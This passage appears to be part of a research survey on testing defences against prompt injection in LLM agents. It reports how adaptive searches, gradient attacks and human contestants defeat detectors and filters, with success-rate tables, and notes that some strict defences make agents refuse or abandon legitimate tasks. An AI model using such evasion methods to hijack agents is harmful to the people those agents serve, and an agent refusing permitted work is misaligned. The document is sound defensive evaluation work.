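The planted text found so far required little access. About 81% of the Common Crawl injections came from the operators of the sites themselves, and most of the rest were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements. None of the reports describes an attacker who used a model's weights or numerical signals. Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the wording techniques in its data as social engineering, meaning appeals to authority, urgency or apparent legitimacy. It classed only 1.8% as garbled text, a category that includes odd punctuation and broken phrasing as well as the output of automated searches.

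On this evidence, real attacks resemble the contest entries more than GCG's output, although most real attackers seem to put in far less work than the contestants did. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a payload from an automated search may contain none of the phrases investigators look for. TAP's prose, in particular, could look the same as human writing.

When attackers did make an effort, much of it went into reaching agents. The fake documentation site needed keywords, supporting pages and GitHub repositories before any agent would find it. The contest and most laboratory studies left out this work.

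The field reports do not state how many hours an attacker spent, how many drafts failed or which models the attacker used for testing, and they seldom identify the intended victim. Most cover public web pages, so they provide little information about attacks through internal documents, private code repositories or the descriptions of connected tools. For an organisation whose agents mainly read these other sources, the low numbers on the open web are weak evidence of safety.

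## Choosing the attacks a defence must face

The success rate reported for a defence depends heavily on which attacks its testers chose. A static test uses a fixed set of payloads written before the defence was known. In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts the payloads to the defence and keeps the ones that work. Some defences that stop almost every attack in a static test stop almost none in an adaptive one.

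### Why a static test can mislead

A defence can pass a static test by recognising the wording of well-known payloads. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect injected instructions. In one banking task, PIGuard removed the commands from AgentDojo's standard payload, leaving the agent nothing harmful to act on. An adapted payload had the same goal but contained no sentence that read as a command. PIGuard let it through unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

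A low attack success rate can also come from the underlying model. The standard payload succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence added to it would seem to work. Nasr and colleagues found that the standard payload never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, while an automated search succeeded against the same model in 75% of scenarios. A static test on that model could not have shown whether a defence worked.

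An automated attack makes a test adaptive only if it takes the defence into account. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested a perplexity filter with both kinds of attack. GCG strings prepared without regard to the filter succeeded 24% of the time on one agent and 22% on another, while strings prepared to get past the filter succeeded 76% and 61% of the time.

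Researchers had already seen this with image classifiers, where many defences against doctored images did well against fixed attacks but failed once somebody adapted the attack. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defences whose designers had already run their own adaptive tests. Readers therefore can't assume that testers tried hard to break a defence just because a paper calls its tests adaptive.

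### Eight defences under white-box attack

Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences in March 2025, including detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of untrusted text and extra training of the model. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The attacker had white-box access to both the agent and the defence, and prepared a separate string for each of 100 test cases.

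The adapted attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. On the Llama agent, the original handwritten instructions had succeeded only 9% of the time, even with no defence in place. One trained detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

The strings usually worked best against the defence they were prepared for, so a tester who reuses payloads that broke another defence is running something closer to a static test.

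These results show that the eight defences could be broken, but they are weak evidence of how easily an outsider could break them. The models were small, and few real attackers have the weights of both the agent and its detector. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone and did not measure how it affected normal use. Their attacks targeted only the agent's first action after reading the payload. When an attack had to collect data and then send it out, they did little to make the second step more likely to succeed.

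Zhan and colleagues' success with GCG also contrasts with the 23% success rate that Hofer and colleagues later measured for tailored GCG payloads on Qwen3-4B. Zhan and colleagues started each test just after the agent had read the payload, and they checked only its next one or two outputs. AgentDojo runs the whole task, which may explain part of the gap.

### The Attacker Moves Second

The broadest test of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and later presented at the USENIX Security conference. Its fourteen authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

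Two of the 12 defences protect only against jailbreaking. The other ten protect against prompt injection, and Nasr and colleagues tested eight of those on AgentDojo, using 80 scenarios from its Slack, Travel and Workspace suites.

They drew on four families of attack:

- Gradient methods use the model's weights, as GCG does.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that come closer to success.
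- Search methods have a language model revise earlier attempts, guided by feedback on how each one did.
- Human testers write and revise payloads themselves.

Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. They used gradients against only one defence, a jailbreak defence, because they consider current gradient methods unreliable for language models. All the AgentDojo results came from search attacks and human attackers. So although the paper argues for assuming a very strong attacker, its main results on agents did not require access to the model's weights.

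The search attacker had information that an outsider might lack. It could see the target's output after each attempt, and if the defence was a detector, it also received the detector's verdict and confidence score. The table shows, for two of the four models, how often the search found a working payload within its limit of 800 queries per scenario and how often AgentDojo's standard payload worked.

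| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the tool output | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
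| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

In the most quoted result, attack success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% with static attacks to above 95% with search. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, that model's static rate was already only 5%, so the low figure is mostly due to the training. Search broke the combination in 99% of scenarios. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static rate by only two percentage points, so a static test would already have raised doubts about it.

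GPT-5 Mini held up better than the other models. With a defence in place, its attack success rates under search ranged from 47% to 81%, compared with 75% without one. Ranking the defences by these figures would be risky, because each comes from a single search per scenario and Nasr and colleagues report high variance between runs. They believe that more attempts in parallel would also break GPT-5 Mini at a high rate, but they did not test this.

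The tests of the remaining two prompt-injection defences did not involve tools. StruQ, a training method, failed every time the attacker tried to make the model output a fixed phrase. Data Sentinel checks whether a piece of text stops a model from repeating a secret word. The attacker got past it every time and made the model do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results therefore provide little evidence about defences that limit an agent's actions. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that most published results for these defences come from static tests.

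### People against automated search

More than 500 people took part in the contest that supplied the human attacks. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it handled each payload, but the organisers did not tell them whether a defence was running, or which one.

The contest and the search shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them. Contest participants together succeeded in all 29, including the nine where the search failed after using all 800 of its queries.

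This comparison favours the people, since a success by any one of them counted. If 300 participants each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 95%. The search had only one run per scenario. The search did better against individuals. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

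The 100% result shows what a large crowd can find, but it is weak evidence that a typical expert would beat the software. The crowd still matters because it broke nine extra scenarios that a defender using only an automated test would have counted as safe.

### AutoDojo

Full-strength attacks like these take skill and effort to set up. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo in June 2026 so that developers could run an adaptive test cheaply and repeatedly. Its attacker doesn't know which defence is running or what the user will ask, and learns only how many times each payload succeeded. A language model uses those counts to write new payloads over six rounds. The same payload has to work across all the user requests that lead the agent to read it.

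Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, an old and easily attacked model, on 389 AgentDojo cases from Banking, Slack and Travel.

| Defence | Type | Static attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Warning in the prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marking of untrusted text | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 54.2% | 49.4% |
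| PIGuard | Detector | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Model that removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Limits on actions | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | Limits on actions | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Limits on actions | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The detectors and filters that performed best in the static test had the largest drop in performance against adapted payloads. CaMeL and ROPE, which control where the details of a tool call may come from, performed as well against the adapted payloads as they did in the static test.

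The gap between the two tests was smaller with stronger models. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo succeeded 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and treat only large differences as findings.

In several rows, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. Ma and colleagues required AutoDojo to return a newly written payload, even when an old one had worked better. A real attacker could use whichever payload worked best. An evaluator should therefore include the known payloads in an adaptive test and count the strongest result.

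Results also depended on how much the user left for the agent to decide. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into those that state the action and all its details, those that leave details such as an amount to be read from a document, and those that tell the agent to do whatever a document asks. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases with the first kind of request, 31.1% with the second and 54.2% with the third. The last figure comes from only 24 cases across four user tasks, but the pattern appeared with most of the other filters too. A test that uses only precise requests could make a filter look much safer than it would be for users who leave more to the agent.

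### AdapTools

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AdapTools*, tested an attack that adapts when an agent refuses to follow a payload. A language model reads the agent's reasoning to work out why it refused, then revises the approach. The attack also picks a harmful tool that fits the user's task, because agents often rejected unrelated requests. Choosing the tool this way assumes an attacker who runs an MCP server and can see the agent's latest tool call. *AdapTools* calls this attacker "grey-box", which is not the usual sense of the term.

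On GPT-4.1 with no defence, AdapTools succeeded 26.1% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the best earlier attack. The defence MELON cut the earlier attack's success rate by three-quarters, to 3.0%, but cut AdapTools' rate by only about half, to 13.3%. Pi-Detector cut AdapTools' rate to 16.1%. AdapTools succeeded more often on the open model Qwen3-8B, at 60.6% with no defence and 33.7% with MELON.

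Wang, Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to the agents' refusals but do not report tuning it separately for MELON or Pi-Detector. An attacker who studied those defences could therefore probably succeed more often. Nasr and colleagues broke MELON in 71–95% of scenarios, depending on the model. They also allowed 800 queries per scenario and counted a scenario as broken if any payload worked, so the two sets of figures measure different things.

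### The dispute over attacker strength

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has ample computing power. They test whether a defence works, leaving aside how hard it is to break. Encryption also relies on limits to the attacker's computing power, but breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform. A defence that a cluster of GPUs can beat in 24 hours does not offer comparable protection.

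The best argument for this standard is that an attack only has to be found once. A skilled group can spend days developing a payload or method, and others can then copy it with almost no effort. Proofpoint has already seen sellers advertise injection tools on criminal forums. The models used to create attacks also keep improving, so testers can't reliably judge next year's likely attacker by today's.

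Other researchers want to measure how much more effort an attacker needs when a defence is in place. *AutoDojo* contrasts its "pragmatic" assessment with the question of whether a defence can be broken in principle. Two studies of jailbreaking offer ways to measure this effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the computation each step of an attack uses, rather than counting all steps equally. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per case by the success rate to get the effort per success, then compares that figure with and without the defence.

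Suppose an attacker uses an average of 10 queries per case on an undefended agent and succeeds half the time. Each success takes 20 queries on average. With a defence, the attacker uses 40 queries per case and succeeds 10% of the time, so each success takes 400. By the measure in *TRACE*, the defence has multiplied the queries needed per success by 20.

The case for this approach is that defenders must choose among imperfect options. If an unlimited attacker can beat every detector, a test that reports only this gives no reason to prefer one detector to another. Most of the planted text found on the web so far is simple, and a detector may stop much of it. Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks and are useful as part of a larger defence. Each extra attempt on a live service also increases the attacker's risk of being caught.

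But a large increase in cost can still leave an attack cheap. At one cent per query, the attacker in the example pays $4 per success instead of 20 cents, which would deter few people who hope to redirect a bank transfer. *PIArena* tested an attack against seven defences on a question-answering task. The attack took an average of 4.6 rounds against the most demanding defence and about one against the least demanding, and averaged about eight seconds per case. Anyone reporting a cost ratio should therefore also give the actual cost and estimate what a success is worth to the attacker.

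Static tests are also a fair way to compare defences' resistance to known payloads, and they are useful for checking that a software update has not broken something. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives every defence the same attacks on the same tasks, on the grounds that a comparison means little if one defence faced a stronger attack than another. Defences may rank differently once the attacker adapts, as PIGuard did in *AutoDojo*.

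| Kind of test | Question it answers | What a low success rate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Does the defence stop these known payloads? | Protection against people who copy them |
| Adaptive, with limited access and budget | Can an ordinary outsider get past it in a few tries? | Protection against that attacker, for now |
| Adaptive, with full knowledge and a large budget | Can a determined expert break it? | Some confidence against new attacks, though no proof |
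| Cost per success | How much more must the attacker spend? | Deterrence, if the cost exceeds the gain |

Much of the disagreement over which attacks to test disappears once it is clear what the defence is claimed to do. If a single success could empty a bank account or leak a company's secrets, the defender needs the full-strength test, because one capable attacker is enough. If each success does little harm and the attacker needs thousands of them to profit, making attacks more expensive may be enough. A vendor who calls a product "secure against prompt injection" is claiming more than that, so the product should have to pass the full-strength test.

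### How much access to allow

A test should give the attacker at least as much access as a real attacker could get, including the weights if the agent runs on an open model. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker should also know how the defence works. On Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues' search attack broke the MELON defence in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

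But more information does not always help an automated attacker. AutoDojo's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when Ma and colleagues gave it the reasons for each failure and PIGuard's internal scores. The writing model's payloads became more focused on evading the detector and less effective at getting the agent to follow them. The drop reflects a weakness in the attack rather than any strength in PIGuard. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running the attack with and without the extra information and reporting the higher success rate.

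An attacker with the model's weights should also run black-box methods, because black-box search did better than GCG in most of Hofer and colleagues' tests.

### How large a budget to set

A success rate under adaptive attack is hard to interpret without the attacker's budget. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested recent models with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker. Against the most robust target, which was also Gemini 4 Argon, 13% of attacks succeeded when the attacker had 150 queries and 34% succeeded at the largest budget. Reporting results at several budgets shows whether the success rate is still rising.

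How soon an attack's success rate levels off depends on the method. AdapTools gained little after five rounds. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's success rate rose only from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve, but most of the late gain came in Travel, where early rounds had found few successful attacks. A larger budget also won't make a poor attack effective. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, an existing automated attack broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and changing its number of turns did not seem to help. A better-designed attack broke 6 with only 25 queries to the target.

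A comparison of attacks can depend on how each method divides its queries between training and individual cases. *PISmith* (2026) trains an attacking model with 15,000 queries to the target and then needs 10 for each case. TAP requires no training but used about 48 queries per case in the same tests, so the trained attacker uses fewer queries in total only after about 390 cases. A test that gives each method the same small number of queries will favour those that need no training. Ma and colleagues saw this when they compared AutoDojo with two trained attackers. Both improved against nearly every defence once they had their full published training budgets, although AutoDojo remained the strongest attack against eight defences.

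### Whether to require fluent payloads

Some testers require payloads to read naturally. This makes the attacker's job harder, so it can make a defence look better than it is. The requirement is fair only if something in the real system would enforce it, such as a filter or a person who reads the text before the agent does.

If the system has a filter, the evaluator can leave it on while the attack adapts, as Shi and colleagues did with Gemini. The attacker then learns how fluent a payload has to be to get past it. A separate perplexity limit chosen by the evaluator might be stricter or looser than the real filter.

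Human readers are harder to account for in a test. AutoDojo lets the attacker change only a marked part of a document, on the assumption that larger changes would arouse suspicion. This limits how much of the document the attacker controls, but it does not show that a person would overlook the payload. An evaluator who wants to claim that users would notice an attack needs to test it on users. There is no reason to impose the limit when the agent reads web pages that nobody else looks at.

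### When to use human testers

The nine scenarios that only people broke are a good reason to include human testers when a failure would do serious harm. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling the testers about every defence in the system. They suggest that researchers who cannot afford a contest spend time trying to break their own defence, since its designers are well placed to know its weak points, and then make it easy for others to try.

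Contest results are better for finding attacks that work than for ranking defences. In one pair of challenges in the Nasr contest, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% against the same model without it. The detector probably did not make the agent easier to attack. Different people may have attempted the two versions, or the same people may have used what they learned from one version on the other. A small team with equal time on each version would give a more reliable comparison.

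### When to stop

An evaluator who wants to know whether a defence can be broken can stop at the first confirmed success that meets the rules of the test. More attacks are useful only for measuring how often the defence breaks or what resources an attacker needs to break it.

Stopping is harder to justify after attacks fail than after one succeeds. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that testers can at most try as hard as possible to break it and fail. A lack of further improvement in a search is not enough reason to stop, because theirs usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries and people still found attacks that it had missed. Results also vary widely between runs, so several fresh starts may find more attacks than a single long search.

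Before taking a failed attack as evidence that a defence works, the evaluator should run the same attack with the defence switched off. If the attack fails there too, the first failure is no evidence for the defence. It also helps to fix the stopping rule in advance, including the methods, the number of fresh starts and the hours of human effort. Otherwise a developer can stop testing as soon as the results look good, even though an attacker could continue.

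## Scoring a test

Most tests of a defence produce a single attack success rate. Two defences can have the same rate even though one fails occasionally on every task and the other fails every time on a few. The rate also doesn't count the legitimate tasks that the defence disrupted, and it is only as reliable as the method used to decide which attacks succeeded.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send ten. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is:

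1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 4.7%, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.953¹⁰, or about 62%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 38%. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 99%.

The 4.7% comes from a Gray Swan benchmark of Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measured rates of 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. The formula's estimate was close for ten attempts but far too high for 100. The benchmark also includes direct injections and jailbreaks, so these figures may not describe indirect injection alone.

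The formula overshoots because some tasks are harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks on 100 tasks succeed 5% of the time on average. If every attempt has a 5% chance of success on every task, ten attempts per task will break about 40 tasks. If attacks always succeed on five tasks and never on the other 95, the average is still 5%, but ten attempts per task break only those five. As long as the attempts on each task are independent, the formula gives the highest possible result for a given average, because when success rates vary between tasks, more of the successes are repeats on tasks already broken.

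The same unevenness explains the GPT-5 results from Hofer and colleagues. Tailored and universal TAP payloads had nearly equal success rates, 4.5% and 4.7%, but the tailored ones broke about 14% of task pairs, meaning they succeeded at least once, while the universal ones broke about 30%. Each pair had 24 runs in all. If every run had the same independent chance of success, either attack would have broken about two-thirds of the pairs. On the pairs it broke, the tailored attack succeeded in roughly 32% of runs and the universal one in roughly 16%. An attacker with a single try would do about equally well with either, but one who can keep trying on many tasks would prefer the universal payloads.

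Some developers now publish both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. Anthropic does so in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July 2026. The table shows results without added safeguards and with the models' extended thinking switched on. The last column applies the formula to the average rate.

| Model and setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios the formula predicts |
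|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 126 |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |

An attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in about a third of the coding scenarios, despite a success rate of only 0.56%. That attacker had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models, which most outsiders could not do.

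Repeating an attack unchanged makes it more likely to succeed, because a model's output varies from run to run. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, using an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Repeating five attacks 25 times each raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%.

### Attackers who learn between attempts

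The formula can also give too low a result, because an attacker can learn from each failure. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), language models attacked other models over up to 15 rounds. The attacking model could see the target's earlier replies, while the target began each round with no memory of previous rounds. Of the 21 scenarios, 11 involved indirect injection, and the targets produced decisions and text without running real tools.

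| Target | Success counting round 1 only | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

If the first-round success rate were zero, the formula would predict no successes in any later round. Success rates were still rising when the test stopped at round 15, a limit Jain and colleagues chose to save computing time.

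On three scenarios, an attacker without memory succeeded in none of 36 trials, compared with 13 of 36 for the same attacker with memory. The attacker had 15 attempts in both cases, to separate learning from repetition. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against a target that started afresh each round, but only 31.5% of the time against one that remembered the earlier rounds. A test of a long conversation may therefore understate the risk to an agent that opens a new session for every email.

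Some researchers measure whether something happens in every trial instead of at least once. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) reports pass^k, which estimates the chance that an agent passes all k trials of the same task. An agent that resists an attack in 8 of 10 trials scores 80% for one trial but only 47% for three, so an attacker with three tries would get through at least once about 53% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of jailbreaking, instead counts an attack as successful only if all k attempts work, so its attack success rate falls as k increases. This rate helps judge whether a payload is reliable, but a low value would falsely reassure a defender for whom one successful attack is disastrous.

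### Differences between tasks

An average can also combine failures that do very different amounts of harm. One of the five attacks in CAISI's test sent a harmless email to a stranger, while another copied a user's largest files, deleted the originals and demanded a ransom. The attack that made the agent download and run a malicious program succeeded more often than the 57% average. Data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that its consequences are serious enough to require protection anyway.

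Two models with similar averages can have different weaknesses. Jain and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the overall rates of successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But when they repeated a scenario in which the model had to protect a secret, attackers succeeded in 30 of 60 trials against Opus and 6 of 60 against GPT-5.4. In another scenario, where the attacker forged the authority to change a paper's review scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 26 of 60 trials and Opus in none. A company choosing a model to handle passwords would learn more from the secret-protection scenario than from the average over all 21.

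### Lost utility and false alarms

A detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 100 of every 10,000 harmless documents. Whether that is tolerable depends partly on how many malicious documents arrive with them. If there are ten and the detector catches nine, it raises 109 alarms, of which about 8% are genuine. A person checking them would soon learn to expect false alarms.

The same detector looks much better on a test set with 100 malicious and 100 harmless documents. It raises about 90 genuine alarms and one false one, so 99% of its alarms are correct. A vendor who reports only that figure tells the buyer little about how the detector would perform on an ordinary inbox. On the open web, where the search described earlier confirmed injections at about eight addresses in every million, false alarms would outnumber genuine ones by more than a thousand to one.

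The harmless documents in the test also have to resemble what the agent will read. A security team's mail contains discussions of prompt injection, and a developer's files contain many commands. A false positive rate measured on news articles would probably underestimate the rate on either.

Utility reflects losses that a detector's false positive rate misses, such as a blocked tool call or an agent that gives up. It also rises when the agent gets more attempts. In a competition organised by Jain and colleagues, the median team's defended agent gave a helpful answer to 96.6% of ordinary requests on the first attempt and 99.1% when allowed up to three. A vendor could make a defence look better by measuring attacks over one attempt and legitimate tasks over three.

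### How automatic judges err

Many tests use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. The judge can miss real successes, which lowers its recall (the share of real successes it recognises), or declare false ones, which lowers its precision (the share of its declared successes that are real).

Hofer and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini, the judge that guided their TAP searches, with AgentDojo's checks of the simulated world. On Qwen3-4B, the judge identified every real success, but only 52.3% of the cases it labelled successful were real successes. Together with its accuracy of 53.1%, these figures imply that it labelled about 98% of all cases successful, so its perfect recall is little evidence that it could tell successes from failures.

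On GPT-5 the judge's accuracy was much higher (85.9%), but its precision was only 29.4%. Only about 6% of the attacks succeeded, so a judge that labelled every case a failure would have been right about 94% of the time. The judge, GPT-5-mini, labelled about 20% of cases as successes, more than three times the true rate. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a judge's quality when most attacks fail.

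The judge and AgentDojo's checks disagreed partly by design. The judge scored only the agent's first response and gave credit for partial progress, which helps a search find promising payloads. AgentDojo's checks cover the result of the whole run, and Hofer and colleagues used them for their published success rates.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored eight jailbreaking methods in several ways. Translating requests into less common languages ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. It ranked last, with 2.7%, when a language model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. On one of the target models, 31 of 50 selected replies had only translated the request back into English.

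Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly declares success in 1% of failed attempts, the chance of at least one false success in 100 failed attempts is about 63%. Somebody should therefore check the declared successes, especially if the test counts a scenario as broken after one success.

Checking the state of the environment avoids most of these problems, and Anthropic has moved towards this method. It used a model to judge its browser test for Claude Opus 4.5, and said the model had near-perfect recall but produced some false positives. For Opus 5, it used a program to judge the browser test.

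Scoring programs also make mistakes. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* argues that strict checks miss attacks that achieve their purpose in an unexpected form, such as sending a stolen message with different wording. CAISI had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before using them. Some attacker goals can also be met by chance. In *LongPIBench* (2026), one model gave the outcome the attacker wanted in a paper-review task 3% of the time with no injection. A test of such goals needs a run without any attack to show how much of the success rate the attack caused.

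### The position of the payload

An agent must read a payload before it can obey it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) moved the injected text to later tool outputs in 20 scenarios, using a GPT-4o-mini agent. Rashidi also recorded how often the agent got far enough to read the injected text, which is needed to calculate the last column below.

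| Tool output holding the payload | Attack success over 20 runs | Runs in which the agent reached it | Success when reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 18 | 67% |
| Second | 20% | 7 | 57% |
| Third | 10% | 7 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0% | 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0% | 1 | 0% |

Most of the drop from 60% to 20% happened because the agent had finished its task before reaching the second tool. The scenarios needed at most three tools, so the zeros in the last two rows result mainly from how Rashidi built the test. An agent doing long tasks would reach later payloads more often.

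The same problem affects comparisons between models. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 had a 0% success rate at every position, but when the payload was in the first tool output, the model called no tools in 9 of 20 runs. Only the other 11 runs are evidence that it resisted. For its Opus 4.5 browser test, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the agent encountered. That makes the rate a better measure of resistance, although it leaves out the benefit of a defence that keeps an agent away from dangerous pages.

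Rashidi also varied the turn budget, the number of steps the agent could take in one run, and found almost no effect. With the payload in the first tool output, attacks succeeded in 60% of runs with a limit of three or five turns and 65% with seven, a difference of one run. These agents usually finished within three steps, so the result may not hold for longer tasks. The turn budget is also different from the 15 rounds in the study by Jain and colleagues, which gave the attacker more attempts.

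### Differences that could be chance

Small tests leave wide margins of error. Rashidi's result of no successes in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16.1% (95% interval). In Anthropic's computer-use tests, one attack success rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when the company added a safeguard. The rise came from one extra success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic called it indistinguishable from noise.

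Results also depend on the luck of the search that produced the payloads, and running the same payloads more times does not remove this variation. *Divide and Inject* (2026) repeated two adaptive attacks three times on each of four models, with the same 81 combinations of task and attacker goal. The standard deviation between searches ranged from 0.7 to 5.8 percentage points. If two defences are each tested with one search, a three-point gap between them could easily disappear in a second test.

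### Tasks that require following what the agent reads

A user might ask a coding agent to install a program by following the program's documentation. The agent then has to act on instructions written by a stranger. A defence that ignores every instruction in a tool output would stop injections in the documentation but also make the task impossible.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* calls these context-dependent tasks, and judged from their designs that 34 of 41 published defences could not support them. It also found none in five existing benchmarks, including AgentDojo, although the AutoDojo study identified four AgentDojo requests that tell the agent to do whatever a document asks. A benchmark needs many such tasks to detect when an overly strict defence makes agents worse at them.

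The survey introduced a benchmark, AgentPI, to fill this gap. In its tasks, the agent must use what it reads to choose a tool, fill in a detail such as an account number, decide between two branches of a plan, make a calculation, or carry out instructions the user told it to follow. The attacks interfere with these same decisions. For example, a false weather report could make the agent choose the wrong branch without containing anything that looks like a command.

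On GPT-4o-mini, the defence Progent stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to another tool, but the agent completed fewer than 30% of legitimate tasks. The defended agent also ran about a fifth faster than the undefended one, which the survey attributes to early refusals. Progent would therefore have ranked highly on security and speed alone. The experiment covered only one old model, so the exact figures may not carry over to current agents.

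*ARGUS* (2026) presents a second benchmark of this kind, AgentLure, with ten tasks in each of four settings that match AgentDojo's. Four people who each used agents for more than 20 hours a week wrote the cases. They deliberately left details out of the user's request so that the agent had to find them in the material it read.

### Reading a results table

In this invented example, a tester ran an agent on 100 attack scenarios, ten times each, and separately on 100 legitimate tasks and 10,000 harmless documents.

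| Measure | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, of 1,000 | 300 | 40 | 60 |
| Scenarios broken at least once, of 100 | 70 | 30 | 8 |
| Attempts in which the agent opened the payload's document | 970 | 960 | 700 |
| Legitimate tasks completed, of 100 | 80 | 76 | 57 |
| Harmless documents flagged, of 10,000 | – | 50 | 300 |

A has the better attack success rate, at 4% to B's 6%, but B is far better by number of scenarios broken, with eight to A's 30. A's 40 successes are spread over close to the 34 scenarios that the formula predicts, so more attempts would probably break more of them. B's 60 successes all fall in its eight scenarios, each of which broke about seven or eight times in ten. If those eight have something in common, such as a request to pay an invoice, the developer may be able to require a person's approval whenever it appears.

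B looks less impressive in the third row. Its agent often stopped before opening the document that held the payload. When it did open the document, the attack succeeded about 8.6% of the time, roughly twice A's rate of 4.2%.

B's false alarms probably explain both the early stops and the lost tasks. B flags 3% of harmless documents. If a task involves ten documents and the agent stops at any alarm, false alarms alone will make about 26% of tasks fail. That would reduce 80 completed tasks to about 59, close to the 57 that B completed. A looks like the better choice for most users, unless repeated attacks are likely and the lost work is acceptable.

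Even this table is not enough to rank the two defences with confidence. A fair comparison would use the same model, tasks and attack budget for both, and would also report:

- whether the attacker adapted to each defence and learned between attempts, or only repeated a fixed payload;
- which scenarios fell and how much harm each would cause;
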